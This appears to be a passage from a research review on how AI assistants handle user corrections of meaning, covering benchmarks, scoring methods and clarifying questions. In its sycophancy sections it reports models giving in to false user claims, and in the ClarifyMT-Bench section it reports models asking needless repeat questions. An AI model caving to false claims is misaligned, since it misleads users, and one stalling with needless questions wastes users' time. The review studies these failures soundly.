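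In coding and planning, the models acknowledged corrections more often than they acted on them, by 7.1 and 3.1 percentage points. In writing, they acted on corrections more often than they acknowledged them, by 10.3 points, because many drafts changed without comment. An answer that doesn't acknowledge a correction therefore isn't necessarily a bad one. The exact share of answers that acknowledged a correction and then ignored it can't be calculated from these totals, but in coding it must be at least 7.1 percent and at most 13.6 percent, the share of answers that weren't revised at all. In writing it can't exceed 5.7 percent. Overall, Pro acknowledged corrections more often than it acted on them, by 2.5 points, while Flash acted on them more often than it acknowledged them, by 3.3 points.

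Lin and colleagues also tried several common ways of managing a long conversation. With the ordinary transcript, the models succeeded on 43.2 percent of tasks and had an average residue score of 0.177. Replacing the transcript with a summary raised success to 48.7 percent but also raised residue to 0.228. A single-state ledger, in which the model keeps one explicit record of the current task, left success almost unchanged at 44.6 percent and raised residue to 0.295. Asking the model to reason step by step made little difference to either measure.

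The proposed explanation is that a summary can preserve what someone said but lose how certain it was. For example, "The user is asking about construction cranes" states the assistant's guess as a fact about the user. In a separate check, 62.5 percent of summaries presented an open question as settled, but only 5 percent adopted the wrong reading, so this can't fully explain the extra residue.

Keeping a list of possible readings gave the worst result, with an average score of 1.029. This may partly be because a model working from several readings is likely to mention more than one, and the judge would count the rejected one as residue.

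These results come from two models in the same family, both now well behind the best available, and one of them was also the judge. Lin and colleagues say that structural residue in code is particularly hard to score, and they didn't check the judge's scores against human scores. The ranking of the task types is more believable than the exact scores. Their explanation has some support from a small follow-up test, in which telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions reduced measured residue to zero.

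### Changes that users accept or reject

A drop in performance after a correction may have nothing to do with correcting. Any extra exchange makes the conversation longer, and that alone could do harm. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, designed a benchmark called Intent-Eval that can tell these apart. (This team is neither the one behind AmbER nor the one that studied contextual inertia.)

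They took 414 of the split tasks that Laban and colleagues had used, covering mathematics, code, database queries and function calls, and made four versions of each conversation. In one task a chef buys four bags of onions, each weighing 50 pounds, at $1.50 a pound. The user reveals these facts one message at a time. After the number of bags comes up, the versions differ:

- The uninterrupted version just continues, and the right answer is $300.
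- In the neutral version, the user asks two questions about the number of bags, such as how it enters the calculation. The answer is still $300.
- In the rejected version, the user suggests two bags instead of four and then says to ignore that. The answer is again $300.
- In the accepted version, the user makes the same suggestion and then confirms it, so the answer becomes $150.

Across eight models, accuracy was 55.43 percent in the uninterrupted version. It was 4.43 points lower with two neutral questions, 5.55 points lower with an accepted change and 8.06 points lower with a rejected one. The accepted change is the most like a correction, because something new replaces something old. It lowered accuracy by only 1.12 points more than the neutral questions, which changed nothing, so most of the drop came from discussing the requirement at all.

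That average hides differences between the kinds of task. Averaging the eight models' published scores separately for each kind gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Task | Uninterrupted | Neutral questions | Accepted change | Rejected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 64.1 | 62.0 | 57.3 | 53.0 |
| Code | 74.8 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 65.0 |
| Database queries | 38.7 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 31.8 |
| Function calls | 45.6 | 41.5 | 41.8 | 40.9 |

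In mathematics, accepted changes lowered scores by 4.7 points more than neutral questions did. In code, they lowered scores by 2 points less, mainly because neutral questions lowered them so much. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, scored 88 percent on code both without interruption and after an accepted change, but 58 percent after neutral questions. The code changes were also unusually simple, since they only renamed a function. So 1.12 points is a fair summary of this benchmark, but a poor estimate of how much a change lowers scores in any particular kind of task.

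In the benchmark's single-turn controls, the models got 90.85 percent right when the message stated the revised task directly, and 85.11 percent right when it stated the original task, suggested the change and accepted it. This drop of 5.74 points is about as large as the one in the longer conversations, and an earlier answer can't have caused it, because there was none. Evidently, an outdated detail in the user's own text can be enough to lower accuracy.

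The wording may be partly to blame in the onion task. The single message says that the chef bought 4 bags and later adds, as an afterthought, "The chef bought 2 bags of onions. Okay, let's do that." Someone reading quickly could take this as two more bags. The crane user's correction, "I mean the bird," is much clearer, and only the assistant mentions machines in that transcript.

To see whether old details reached the answers, Chen and colleagues collected cases from the eight models and two more in which a model was right in the uninterrupted version but wrong after a change. After a rejected change, the rejected detail appeared in 446 of 748 such errors (59.63 percent). After an accepted change, the replaced detail appeared in 201 of 649 (30.97 percent).

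In one case, the user suggested raising a worker's pay from $0.80 to $0.90 per task, then rejected the idea, but GPT-5.6 Luna still calculated with $0.90. In another, the user accepted a change in a car payment from 20 to 21 percent of a paycheck, but Claude Sonnet 5 still used 20. Both wrong totals follow directly from the outdated figures. Other cases are less certain, because the automatic check also counted old details that appeared only in an explanation or a comment.

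A simple tendency to favour the latest figure would produce the same difference, because the unwanted figure is the more recent one in the rejected version and the older one in the accepted version. The difference therefore doesn't establish that explicitly rejected content is especially hard to drop, which would be a problem for corrections such as "not the machine". In the crane conversation, a tendency to favour the latest item would help the user, since the bird comes last.

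Intent-Eval's results also show no sign of relapse as people keep talking after an accepted change. In four of the models, adding four rounds of neutral questions after an accepted change lowered accuracy by a further 3.50 points, compared with 8.13 points when four such rounds were added to an uninterrupted conversation. The comparison isn't exact, because the first interruption usually does the most harm and the conversations with an accepted change had already had one. Repeatedly proposing and rejecting changes lowered accuracy much more, by 20.77 points after four rounds.

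### How common the failure is

In Lin and colleagues' tasks, models revised 86 to 94 percent of their answers after a correction, depending on the type of task. They rarely refused outright to switch, even in code. The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that assistants usually ignore a clear correction.

Partial carry-over is better supported, though it also affected a minority of answers. With the ordinary transcript, the average residue score was 0.177, and 1.2 percent of answers scored 2 or more. If the judge gave whole-number scores starting at zero, at most about 16.5 percent of answers contained any residue.

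Intent-Eval allows a similar estimate. The ten models together got about 2,190 tasks right when uninterrupted. After an accepted change, 201 of these (9 percent) became wrong answers that contained the replaced detail. Some might have gone wrong on a second attempt anyway, and the count leaves out right answers that mentioned the old detail unnecessarily. The two estimates measure different things, but neither suggests that the replaced information still affects answers after most corrections.

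Tack and colleagues found that strong recent models lose little when a user changes a detail. On school mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 scored 99.0 percent when it got the whole task at once and 97.0 percent when the user revised two details. When the user switched tasks twice, its score fell to 87.5 percent. They also asked the older GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted, and it was right 96 to 98 percent of the time after revised details and 82 to 89 percent after switched tasks.

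By their definitions, switching from the machine to the bird revises a detail, because the user still wants a weight. This suggests that current models should usually handle the correction. I would be cautious about this inference, because each of these conversations ends with a published problem in its original form, so the user's revision always restores a version that the model may have seen in training.

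Good averages can also hide unreliable behaviour. *SpecPath* (2026) gave coding agents the same final requirements either directly or through different histories of revisions. Average accuracy was almost the same both ways, but in 35 of 100 sets where an agent succeeded with the direct request, it failed at least once with an equivalent history. This doesn't mean that a revision causes failure 35 percent of the time, because each set gave the agent more than one chance to fail and some failures may be luck. Still, one successful correction is weak evidence that the same model will handle the next one.

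The study most like the crane conversation has the worst results, but it is also the oldest. Balaraman and colleagues took questions with two possible readings and gave GPT-3 Davinci an answer to the wrong reading, followed by a user's correction. They then compared its reply with the answer it gave when asked the corrected question directly. The two matched exactly in 11.7 percent of cases, and in 31.9 percent when the prompt included ten examples of successful corrections.

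A mismatch could occur even when the model had dropped the old reading. One user asked who plays the leprechaun in the *Leprechaun* film, was told Warwick Davis, and explained that they meant *Leprechaun: Origins*. Davinci then named Linden Porco, though it had answered Dylan Postl when asked about that film directly. It no longer named Davis, but its two answers about the new film were inconsistent. "Ministry of Information" also didn't match "British Ministry of Information". Without examples, Davinci often replied "unknown".

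In a separate test, again with ten examples, Davinci rewrote the original question to reflect the correction. Two of the researchers rated how well the rewrites avoided the misunderstanding, giving them an average of 4.56 out of 5. So the model could often work out what the user meant, even though its answers were unreliable. Davinci is too old to show how current assistants behave, but the design would work for testing them.

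No published study seems to test whether assistants return to a word's dominant sense after a user has named another. Research on word senses mostly uses isolated sentences. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), for instance, tests models on pairs of phrases like "marinated lamb", with no user to correct them. Research on corrections deals with numbers, function names, audiences and film titles rather than word senses. Balaraman and colleagues come closest, but they studied questions that were ambiguous as a whole, not single ambiguous words, and they didn't record which reading was more common.

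The frequency of a sense could matter in a way none of these experiments would detect. Buying four bags of onions is no more usual than buying two, so only the conversation could have led a model back to four. When a model goes back to the machine sense, the conversation and the word's usual meaning may both be responsible. That might make relapses more common for words than for numbers. But a short answer about a bird's weight has little structure in which an old assumption could remain unnoticed, so it is more like the writing tasks, where residue was lowest, than like a program.

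## How to measure whether a correction has worked

Researchers could test how an assistant handles corrections of word sense by having a simulated user ask about 100 ambiguous words, using questions that fit both common senses of each word. The user always wants the rarer sense, corrects any answer about the dominant one, and then asks follow-up questions, as in the crane conversation. One overall score wouldn't show where a conversation went wrong, so the test needs five separate rates. The counts below are invented for illustration.

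| Rate | What it counts | Out of | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | First answers about the dominant sense | All opening questions | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Acknowledgement | Replies that accept the correction in words | All corrections | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Sense used next | Replies mainly about the intended sense | All corrections | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Residue | Replies with anything left over from the rejected reading | Replies mainly about the intended sense | 9 of 72 (12.5%) |
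| Relapse | Conversations that return to the rejected reading within three more questions | Conversations whose second answer was mainly about the intended sense | 6 of 72 (8.3%) |

In the other 20 conversations, the assistant answered about the rarer sense, covered both senses or asked a clarifying question. The user had nothing to correct, so these conversations don't count toward the other four rates.

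The choice of denominator can change which model looks better. Suppose a second model switched to the intended sense after only 40 of 80 corrections and left residue in 5 of those 40 replies. Its residue rate is also 12.5 percent. If researchers divided by all 80 corrections instead, its rate would be 6 percent against the first model's 11, but only because it switched less often.

The share of conversations that contain a relapse is hard to interpret without the number of questions asked after the correction. If an assistant relapses on 2 percent of those questions, independently each time, it will relapse at least once in about 6 percent of conversations with three such questions and 18 percent of those with ten. The questions also have to make a relapse possible. "How tall are they?" does, but "What do the birds eat?" doesn't, because it states the intended sense again.

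Acknowledgement needs its own rate because it is a poor guide to the other rates. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged answers from 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. About a third contained an explicit apology, and 59 percent of those kept the original claim, compared with 68 percent of replies without an apology. Keeping the claim was often right, since about 96 percent of the answers to factual questions had been correct. But if a user asking about cranes says "I mean the bird" and the assistant apologises, then gives more tonnages, the correction has failed.

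Researchers should also run each conversation several times. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 replies to each objection to test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer because the user objects. They point out that a model that abandons the correct answer in 20 percent of runs will still keep it in its single most likely reply. A test based only on that reply would give a rate of zero.

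### Scoring residue

Lin and colleagues express residue as a formula:

residue = max(0, φ(answer, rejected reading) − φ(answer, intended reading))

Here φ is the support that an answer gives to a reading. The definition leaves open how to measure it, but one simple way is to count sentences. If a ten-sentence answer to the corrected crane question has six sentences about machines and four about birds, the score is 6 − 4 = 2. If it has two about machines and eight about birds, 2 − 8 is negative, so the score is 0.

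That zero is a problem because the second answer contains residue. The formula gives 0 whenever the intended reading has at least as much support as the rejected one, so it would miss "model and configuration" in an answer otherwise about birds. The formula works better as a measure of how badly an answer failed to switch. Lin and colleagues also allow a broader definition, under which any trace of the rejected reading counts as residue. Their published scores are more useful than the formula suggests because they came from a model judge that looked for such traces.

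For word senses, it seems best to count every answer that mentions the rejected sense, then compare that count with the count for the same question asked clearly from the start. An article about the crane as a bird may mention that the machine was named after it, even when there was no correction. If 9 of 72 answers given after a correction mention the other sense, and 2 of 72 answers to clear questions do too, the earlier conversation accounts for about 7 of the 9.

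### Controls that isolate the cause

A failure after "I mean the bird" could have several causes. Each of these controls removes or reverses one of them:

- **Single-turn control.** The user asks "How much does a crane, the bird, weigh?" in a fresh conversation.
- **Correction before the first answer.** The user writes "How much does a crane weigh? I mean the bird" in one message. If errors are more common here than in the single-turn control, the model has trouble with the revised wording itself, as the single-message tests in Intent-Eval suggested.
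- **Neutral text in place of the first answer.** The transcript keeps its length and order but contains nothing about machines.
- **Dominant sense intended.** The transcript contains an answer about the bird, and the user writes "I mean the machine". This is the reversed crane conversation, in which frequency can't explain an error.

In the last control, researchers usually have to write the model's first answer themselves, because the model would seldom use the rarer sense unprompted. If they also write the first answer in the main test, every model is tested on the same 100 corrections, rather than only on corrections for the words it misread.

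A model may abandon an answer it didn't write for no good reason. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that an early, partly trained version of OLMo-3 7B dropped planted answers 46 percent of the time after a neutral message. A finished assistant is probably steadier, but the test should still include a neutral follow-up, such as "Can you say a little more?", to estimate how often the model would switch to the bird without the correction.

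The wording has to match across versions too. SycEval, an earlier benchmark, reported that models yield more to objections made before they answer than to objections made afterwards. Gupta and colleagues noticed that, at the two mildest of the benchmark's four levels of objection, only the objection made before the answer named an alternative. They added a later objection that also named one. Across five tests, naming an alternative raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14 to 49 percentage points. When naming was held equal, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five tests.

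A crane test could go wrong in the same way if the early correction were "I mean the bird" and the later one were "That's not what I meant". Even the placement of a format instruction can affect the results. When Gupta and colleagues moved one from the objection to the question, yielding rose by 19.0 points in one small model and fell by 7.8 points in another, on the same 36 questions.

### One error rate, three causes

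Now suppose researchers run the controls on three models, with the same 100 words and planted first answers. An error is any answer that fails to give correct information about the intended sense. These counts of errors are also invented, as an illustration:

| Version | Frequency model | Anchoring model | Ignorance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about the dominant sense, then a correction | 20 | 20 | 20 |
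| Single-turn control | 18 | 2 | 19 |
| Correction before the first answer | 19 | 3 | 20 |
| First answer replaced by neutral text | 19 | 3 | 19 |
| Answer about the rarer sense, then a correction to the dominant one | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Rarer sense, asked about without the ambiguous word | 2 | 2 | 19 |

Each of the three models fails on 20 of the 100 corrections. The anchoring model does well when the transcript contains no misleading answer and badly when it contains one, whichever sense that answer was about. Deleting the first answer would fix most of the anchoring model's errors but almost none of the other two models'.

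The four controls can't separate frequency from ignorance, because both cause errors even in a fresh conversation, and in both cases the errors disappear when the user wants the dominant sense. The last row separates them. For "crane", the question might be "How much does *Grus grus* weigh?", which uses the scientific name of the common crane. A model that fails because of frequency can answer this but goes back to machines when the question says "crane", while a model that fails because of ignorance can't answer under any name. A model might also have information about the bird but not connect it with the word "crane", so researchers should ask it to list the word's meanings as well.

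With 100 words, a count of 20 has a margin of error of about 8 either way, so it differs meaningfully from a count of 3 but not from a count of 18.

Real results would probably be less tidy. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in the first version, 2 in the single-turn control and 6 when the user corrects it to the dominant sense. Most of its errors would depend on the earlier answer, but that answer would cause far more errors when it used the dominant sense. The errors would then come from frequency and anchoring acting together.

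### Conversations with a checkable last answer

Scoring a conversation usually requires a person or a model to read it. In July 2026, Tack and colleagues published a method that avoids this by working backwards from a problem that already has a checkable answer.

The researchers used GPT 5.1 to split each published problem into a goal and its conditions, and made the complete request the end point of a conversation. They then invented the earlier messages. To create a revision, they changed one value in a condition, so the user might first ask for a restaurant in New York and later correct this to Brooklyn. To create a switch of task, they added a related earlier request, such as finding a restaurant before booking a table. They also held some conditions back until later messages.

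A program ordered these events so that the user never corrected a value before stating it, then wrote the messages, with openings such as "Wait, I need to correct that". GPT 5.1 also screened out invented details that would have changed the final answer. Since every conversation ended with the original problem, the original benchmark's checker could score the last reply.

Each conversation in the main test had two late details, two revisions and two switches. The table shows percent accuracy, first with the whole problem in one message and then at the end of such a conversation.

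| Model | Mathematics | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
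| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

Several models, including GPT 5.1, used up their allowance of 100 tool calls per message, so the zeros don't mean that a model misunderstood every request.

Corrections explain little of GPT 5.5's 18.5-point fall in mathematics. Revisions alone lowered its score by 2 points, or 4 problems out of 200, far less than task switches did. Late details alone lowered its score to 96.0, and revisions and switches together lowered it to 84.5. In other areas, revisions alone led it to answer 3 fewer of 100 database queries and 4 fewer of 100 research questions correctly, but it solved 2 more of 50 software repair problems with revisions than without. These differences are so small that chance could explain them.

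Tack and colleagues also found that additional changes, rather than longer conversations, lowered GPT 5.1's mathematics score. The model scored 87.0 percent after four messages containing one late detail, one revision and one switch. With three more messages that repeated earlier ones, it scored 87.5 percent. When those three messages introduced further changes instead, it scored 82.0 percent.

The method could work for "crane", because a program can easily distinguish kilograms from tonnes in the last answer. It would need one adjustment, because Tack and colleagues' user states the wrong value before correcting it, whereas the crane user never mentions machines. Checking the last answer this way would also miss traces of the machine sense. An assistant that gives the bird's weight correctly and then compares it with a tower crane would get full marks.

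### Correcting a meaning and disputing a fact

If a test contains only corrections like "I mean the bird", an assistant that agrees with everything will score perfectly, because users are the authority on what they meant. Adding false factual claims, such as that a tower crane weighs 50 kilograms, would identify such an assistant, because it would agree with those too.

A fair test therefore needs objections that the model should resist. After the same answer about tower cranes, the user could write one of these:

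- "I mean the bird." The model should switch.
- "No, a tower crane weighs about 50 kilograms." The model should keep its answer.
- "I mean the bird, which weighs about 200 kilograms." The model should switch to the bird but reject the figure.

A simple score is the percentage of meaning corrections the model follows minus the percentage of false claims it accepts. A model that follows 95 percent of the corrections and accepts 20 percent of the false claims scores 75. A model that always accepts what the user says scores 0, as does one that never changes its answer.

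*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) similarly scores two opposite failures on the same questions. Sycophancy is giving the user's answer when it is wrong, and stubbornness is keeping the original answer when new information supports another. An assistant that keeps discussing the machine after the user says "I mean the bird" resembles the stubborn case, though the new information is about what the user meant, not about the world.

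Recent models sometimes give in to false claims. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), false counter-claims turned 13 to 27.5 percent of initially correct judgments into wrong ones, depending on the model. Just asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 percent of answers.

*Geometric Parrots* (2026) found a much wider range in models that answer questions about images. After subtracting changes that also occurred without a false claim, the rate of giving way ranged from 6 to 73 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way least, but it was also the least likely to accept a valid correction. Grok 4.6 resisted false claims about as well and accepted many more valid corrections. A test using only false claims would have rated the two models about equally.

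*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user applied pressure over five messages. The models wrongly gave up a supported position in 33 percent of the conversations designed to provoke sycophancy (range 14 to 46 percent). The judge never found a model refusing to update when the user supplied good evidence, even when the instructions told models to put accuracy first. This suggests that a model can resist pressure and still accept corrections, though the cases with good evidence may have been easy. Of the failures the judge cited, 94 percent came after the first reply, so a test that ended there would have missed most of them.

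A more basic reason to include false claims of similar form is that they help show whether a model can tell a true correction from a false one. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated what an objection does, such as calling an answer wrong, from any alternative answer it supplies. On short factual questions, open models rarely corrected an error because the user had called it wrong, but they often adopted an answer the user supplied, whether it was true or false. Stating the right answer corrected 75 to 95 percent of the 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B repeated when asked again, depending on the wording. A model might therefore switch to "the bird" just because the word appears in the last message.

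Tone and reply length can distort the comparison. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) averages results over 11 challenges, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately", because models yielded more to the more aggressive ones. Meaning corrections and false claims should therefore be equally forceful. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that in models of up to 8 billion parameters, resisting pressure and accepting correction seemed to conflict partly because the test cut off the models' reasoning. With more room to reason, the models corrected themselves more without becoming correspondingly easier to mislead.

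### When the judge is wrong

Searching for certain words is the simplest way to score thousands of replies, but it can fail badly with corrections. Tran's program would mark "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" correct when the answer was Hopper. A search for "machine" would flag "You meant the bird, not the machine" as residue and miss a paragraph about lifting capacity. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir (2026) found that word matching underestimated, by 18 to 24 percentage points, how often models gave way.

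Many researchers use a language model as the judge instead, but its reliability depends on the question. Alnasser and colleagues compared their judge with a human expert using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.94 for whether a reply contained an apology, but only 0.52 for whether it kept, softened, dropped or replaced the original claim. Two human experts agreed with each other only slightly more on that second question, with a kappa of 0.54. When the question was simplified to whether the reply kept or dropped the claim, the judge's kappa rose to 0.67.

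By analogy, a judge should find it fairly easy to tell whether a reply is mainly about birds or machines, but harder to tell how much of the old answer remains in it, especially in its structure.

Even a good judge can give a misleading rate when the thing it looks for is rare. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the error with two quantities. For residue, sensitivity is the share of replies with residue that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of clean replies that it passes. Then:

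observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 5 percent of replies contain residue, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. It will flag 4 percent of all replies correctly and 9.5 percent wrongly, for an observed rate of 13.5 percent. About 70 percent of its flags are false alarms. If researchers know how accurate the judge is, they can reverse the calculation:

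true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.135 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.05

To estimate the judge's accuracy, people have to label a large sample of the replies. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a less accurate judge, it took about 200 labels to get a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. If the residue rate is around 5 percent, an interval that wide could hardly distinguish a model with a low rate from one with a higher rate.

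Each model may also need its own sample for estimating the judge's accuracy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one estimate to several models can reverse a comparison. Suppose a second model leaves residue in 10 percent of replies, twice as often as the first, but writes so plainly that the judge wrongly flags only 2 percent of its clean replies. Its observed rate is 9.8 percent, lower than the first model's 13.5 percent. Correcting both rates with the first model's figures gives 5 percent for the first model and roughly zero for the second, whose true rate is 10 percent.

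## Asking first or answering for several senses

An assistant can sometimes avoid a correction like the crane user's by asking "Do you mean the bird or the machine?" before it answers, or by giving the machine's tonnage and adding, "If you mean the bird, most species weigh a few kilograms." *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares both options with guessing the likeliest meaning, and argues that none of the three is always best. An answer that covers every meaning is tedious to listen to while driving, for example, and some people would rather get a guess than a question.

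The choice also affects what the model reads later. Asking whether the user means the bird or the machine adds no paragraph about counterweights to the transcript, so there is less text to bias later answers toward the machine. Answering for both senses adds that paragraph, and the assistant still won't know which crane the user means if they then ask, "How tall are they?"

### When a question is worth the user's time

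A correct guess costs the user nothing, while a question costs every user a few seconds, including those who meant the machine all along. Asking is therefore better than guessing when

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of a question

Suppose again that the machine is 80 percent likely. Reading a wrong answer, correcting it and waiting for another takes the user 30 seconds, answering a question takes 10, and reading an extra labelled sentence takes 4. If the user wants a one-page report on cranes, a wrong guess costs 180 seconds and a second, unwanted report costs 60. With these invented figures, the average costs per user in seconds are:

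| Request | Guess the likelier sense | Ask | Answer for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, machine 80% likely | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Weight, both senses equally likely | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| One-page report, machine 80% likely | 36 | 10 | 60 |

For the question about weight, answering for both senses is best, and asking is better than guessing only if the guess would be wrong more than a third of the time (10/30). For the report, asking is clearly best.

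The figures in the table hold only if every correction works. If one in ten fails and takes the user another minute, a wrong guess about weight wastes an average of 36 seconds instead of 30, and asking saves time once the chance of error passes 28 percent. An assistant that handles corrections badly should therefore ask more often.

Decision theorists call the expected benefit of a question its value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash calculate this value before deciding whether to ask. The model estimated how likely each possible intention was, predicted the user's replies, and asked only if the expected gain outweighed the burden of asking. In tests that included guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the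 method depends on the model's own estimates. If a model wrongly estimates a 99 percent chance that "crane" means the machine, it will calculate almost no benefit from asking.

Berant and colleagues trained a model, Gemma 2 9B, to weigh the costs itself. For each conversation they told it the price of a question (α) and of each word in the final answer (β), and rewarded it according to

reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words

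Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100. Suppose guessing "machine" scores 80 on average and knowing the sense scores 100. Asking a question is then worthwhile if the penalty for asking, α, is below 20 points. Adding 15 words to cover the bird sense as well is worthwhile if the penalty per extra word, β, is below about 1.3 points.

After training, the model asked in 55 percent of conversations about ambiguous questions when there was no penalty for asking, and in 18 percent when the penalty, α, was 20. Stating the penalties in a prompt worked less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty for asking rose, going from 24 to 50 percent. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often as the penalty rose, but it gave several answers in 58 to 67 percent of conversations, even when the penalty for words was high. An instruction such as "ask only when it's worth it" may therefore not be enough, at least for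 models of that generation.

### What people do

People seem to make a similar trade-off. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to imagine situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. When participants didn't know the customer's taste, they tended to list all the drinks if there were four, but were more likely to ask what kind the customer wanted if there were eight. "Crane" has only two common senses, so this pattern favours a short answer covering both.

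When mistakes are easy to fix, people often don't ask. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations in which one person told another what to build in Minecraft. The builders rarely asked about ambiguous references. One builder, told to put blocks on each side of "the previous one", placed some, then moved them after learning that the phrase meant a different block. A language model given the same conversation asked which block was meant.

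Many of the ambiguous phrases in those conversations, such as "that's great", were harmless, so there was no reason to ask about them. Guessing what someone means and correcting the guess if it's wrong is a normal way to cooperate, as long as the correction works.

### How often models ask

Models rarely ask for clarification without being prompted to. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. No model asked for clarification on more than about 5 percent of the ambiguous ones. Models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages, which suggests that search assistants may be especially unlikely to ask.

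When Su and Cardie instead asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie conclude that models notice ambiguity but don't show it. Models do notice more ambiguity than they show, but those percentages overstate how much they notice, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. The study also counted a reply that covered several readings as an answer, so the low rate of clarifying questions doesn't mean that models guessed a single reading the other 95 percent of the time.

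Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, tested the decision over several messages. They sort ambiguity into five types:

- Linguistic ambiguity comes from the wording and includes word senses, as in "Please tell me about the seal."
- Intent ambiguity leaves the task unclear, as in "Help me write a report."
- Contextual ambiguity leaves out a person, place or time, such as the day for which someone wants a weather forecast.
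- Epistemic ambiguity depends on knowledge or standards that the user hasn't shared, as in "Recommend a good movie."
- Interactional ambiguity arises when a user's reply is itself unclear, such as "Sort of, I guess."

The benchmark has 1,020 opening requests, covering the first four types, and the assistant should respond to each with a clarifying question. For the seal, it could ask whether the user means the animal or the stamp. Six kinds of simulated user then reply, which gives 6,120 conversations. The assistant should now answer the precise user, who supplies the missing detail, and the refusing user, who tells it to go ahead without it. The other four are vague, change the subject, contradict themselves or say something false, so the assistant should ask them again.

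The table shows how often models made the wrong choice, in percent. The first column covers only requests with an ambiguous word.

| Model | Answered the first request without asking | Answered after a vague reply | Asked again after a precise reply | Asked again after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.6 | 5.2 | 63.2 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8 | 4.5 | 51.3 | 85.5 |
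| GPT-4.1 | 21.2 | 18.1 | 30.8 | 59.3 |
| o3 | 9.4 | 26.7 | 44.1 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 | 24.4 | 51.7 | 55.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.6 | 63.5 | 3.4 | 27.1 |
| Average of all ten models | 24.5 | 22.7 | 34.2 | 55.6 |

On average, models answered about a quarter of the ambiguous-word requests when they should have asked. That is far less often than Su and Cardie's results suggest, probably because of the instructions. Luo and colleagues told each model to choose between answering and asking, and to begin its reply with "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". These instructions remind models that they can ask, and leave no obvious room for a labelled answer for each sense.

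Luo and colleagues' scores for the second message suggest that models are biased towards asking needlessly, although the paper concludes that they are biased towards answering too soon. Across the ten models, the assistant asked needlessly in about 45 percent of conversations with precise or refusing users, and answered too soon in about 22 percent of those with the four unhelpful kinds of user. A user asking about cranes who replies "the bird" is a precise user, and another question would be annoying.

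They also report that models get worse as conversations continue, with GPT-4.1 falling from 77.7 percent on the first message to 56.9 percent on the second. Most of this fall seems to come from the scoring. For all ten models, the second-message figure is within a point of the product of the separate scores for the two messages, as if a conversation counted as correct only when both decisions were right. GPT-4.1's second decision, scored alone, was right 72.1 percent of the time.

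The proposed remedy, ClarifyAgent, works in separate steps: it extracts what the user has said, predicts what kind of user this is, tracks which details are missing, and then decides whether to ask. This raised Llama 3.1 8B from 71.2 to 88.4 percent and Qwen 2.5 7B from 57.9 to 88.0 percent. But ClarifyAgent sorts users into the same six kinds that the benchmark simulates, an advantage it wouldn't have with real people.

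### Unclear references

"Why can it fly?" is ambiguous if the conversation has mentioned both a helicopter and an owl. Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, put questions like this to five models after a short passage mentioning two possible referents and one impossible one, such as a drum. They accepted any clarifying question, any tentative answer that named at least one of the things mentioned, and any firm answer that covered both possible referents.

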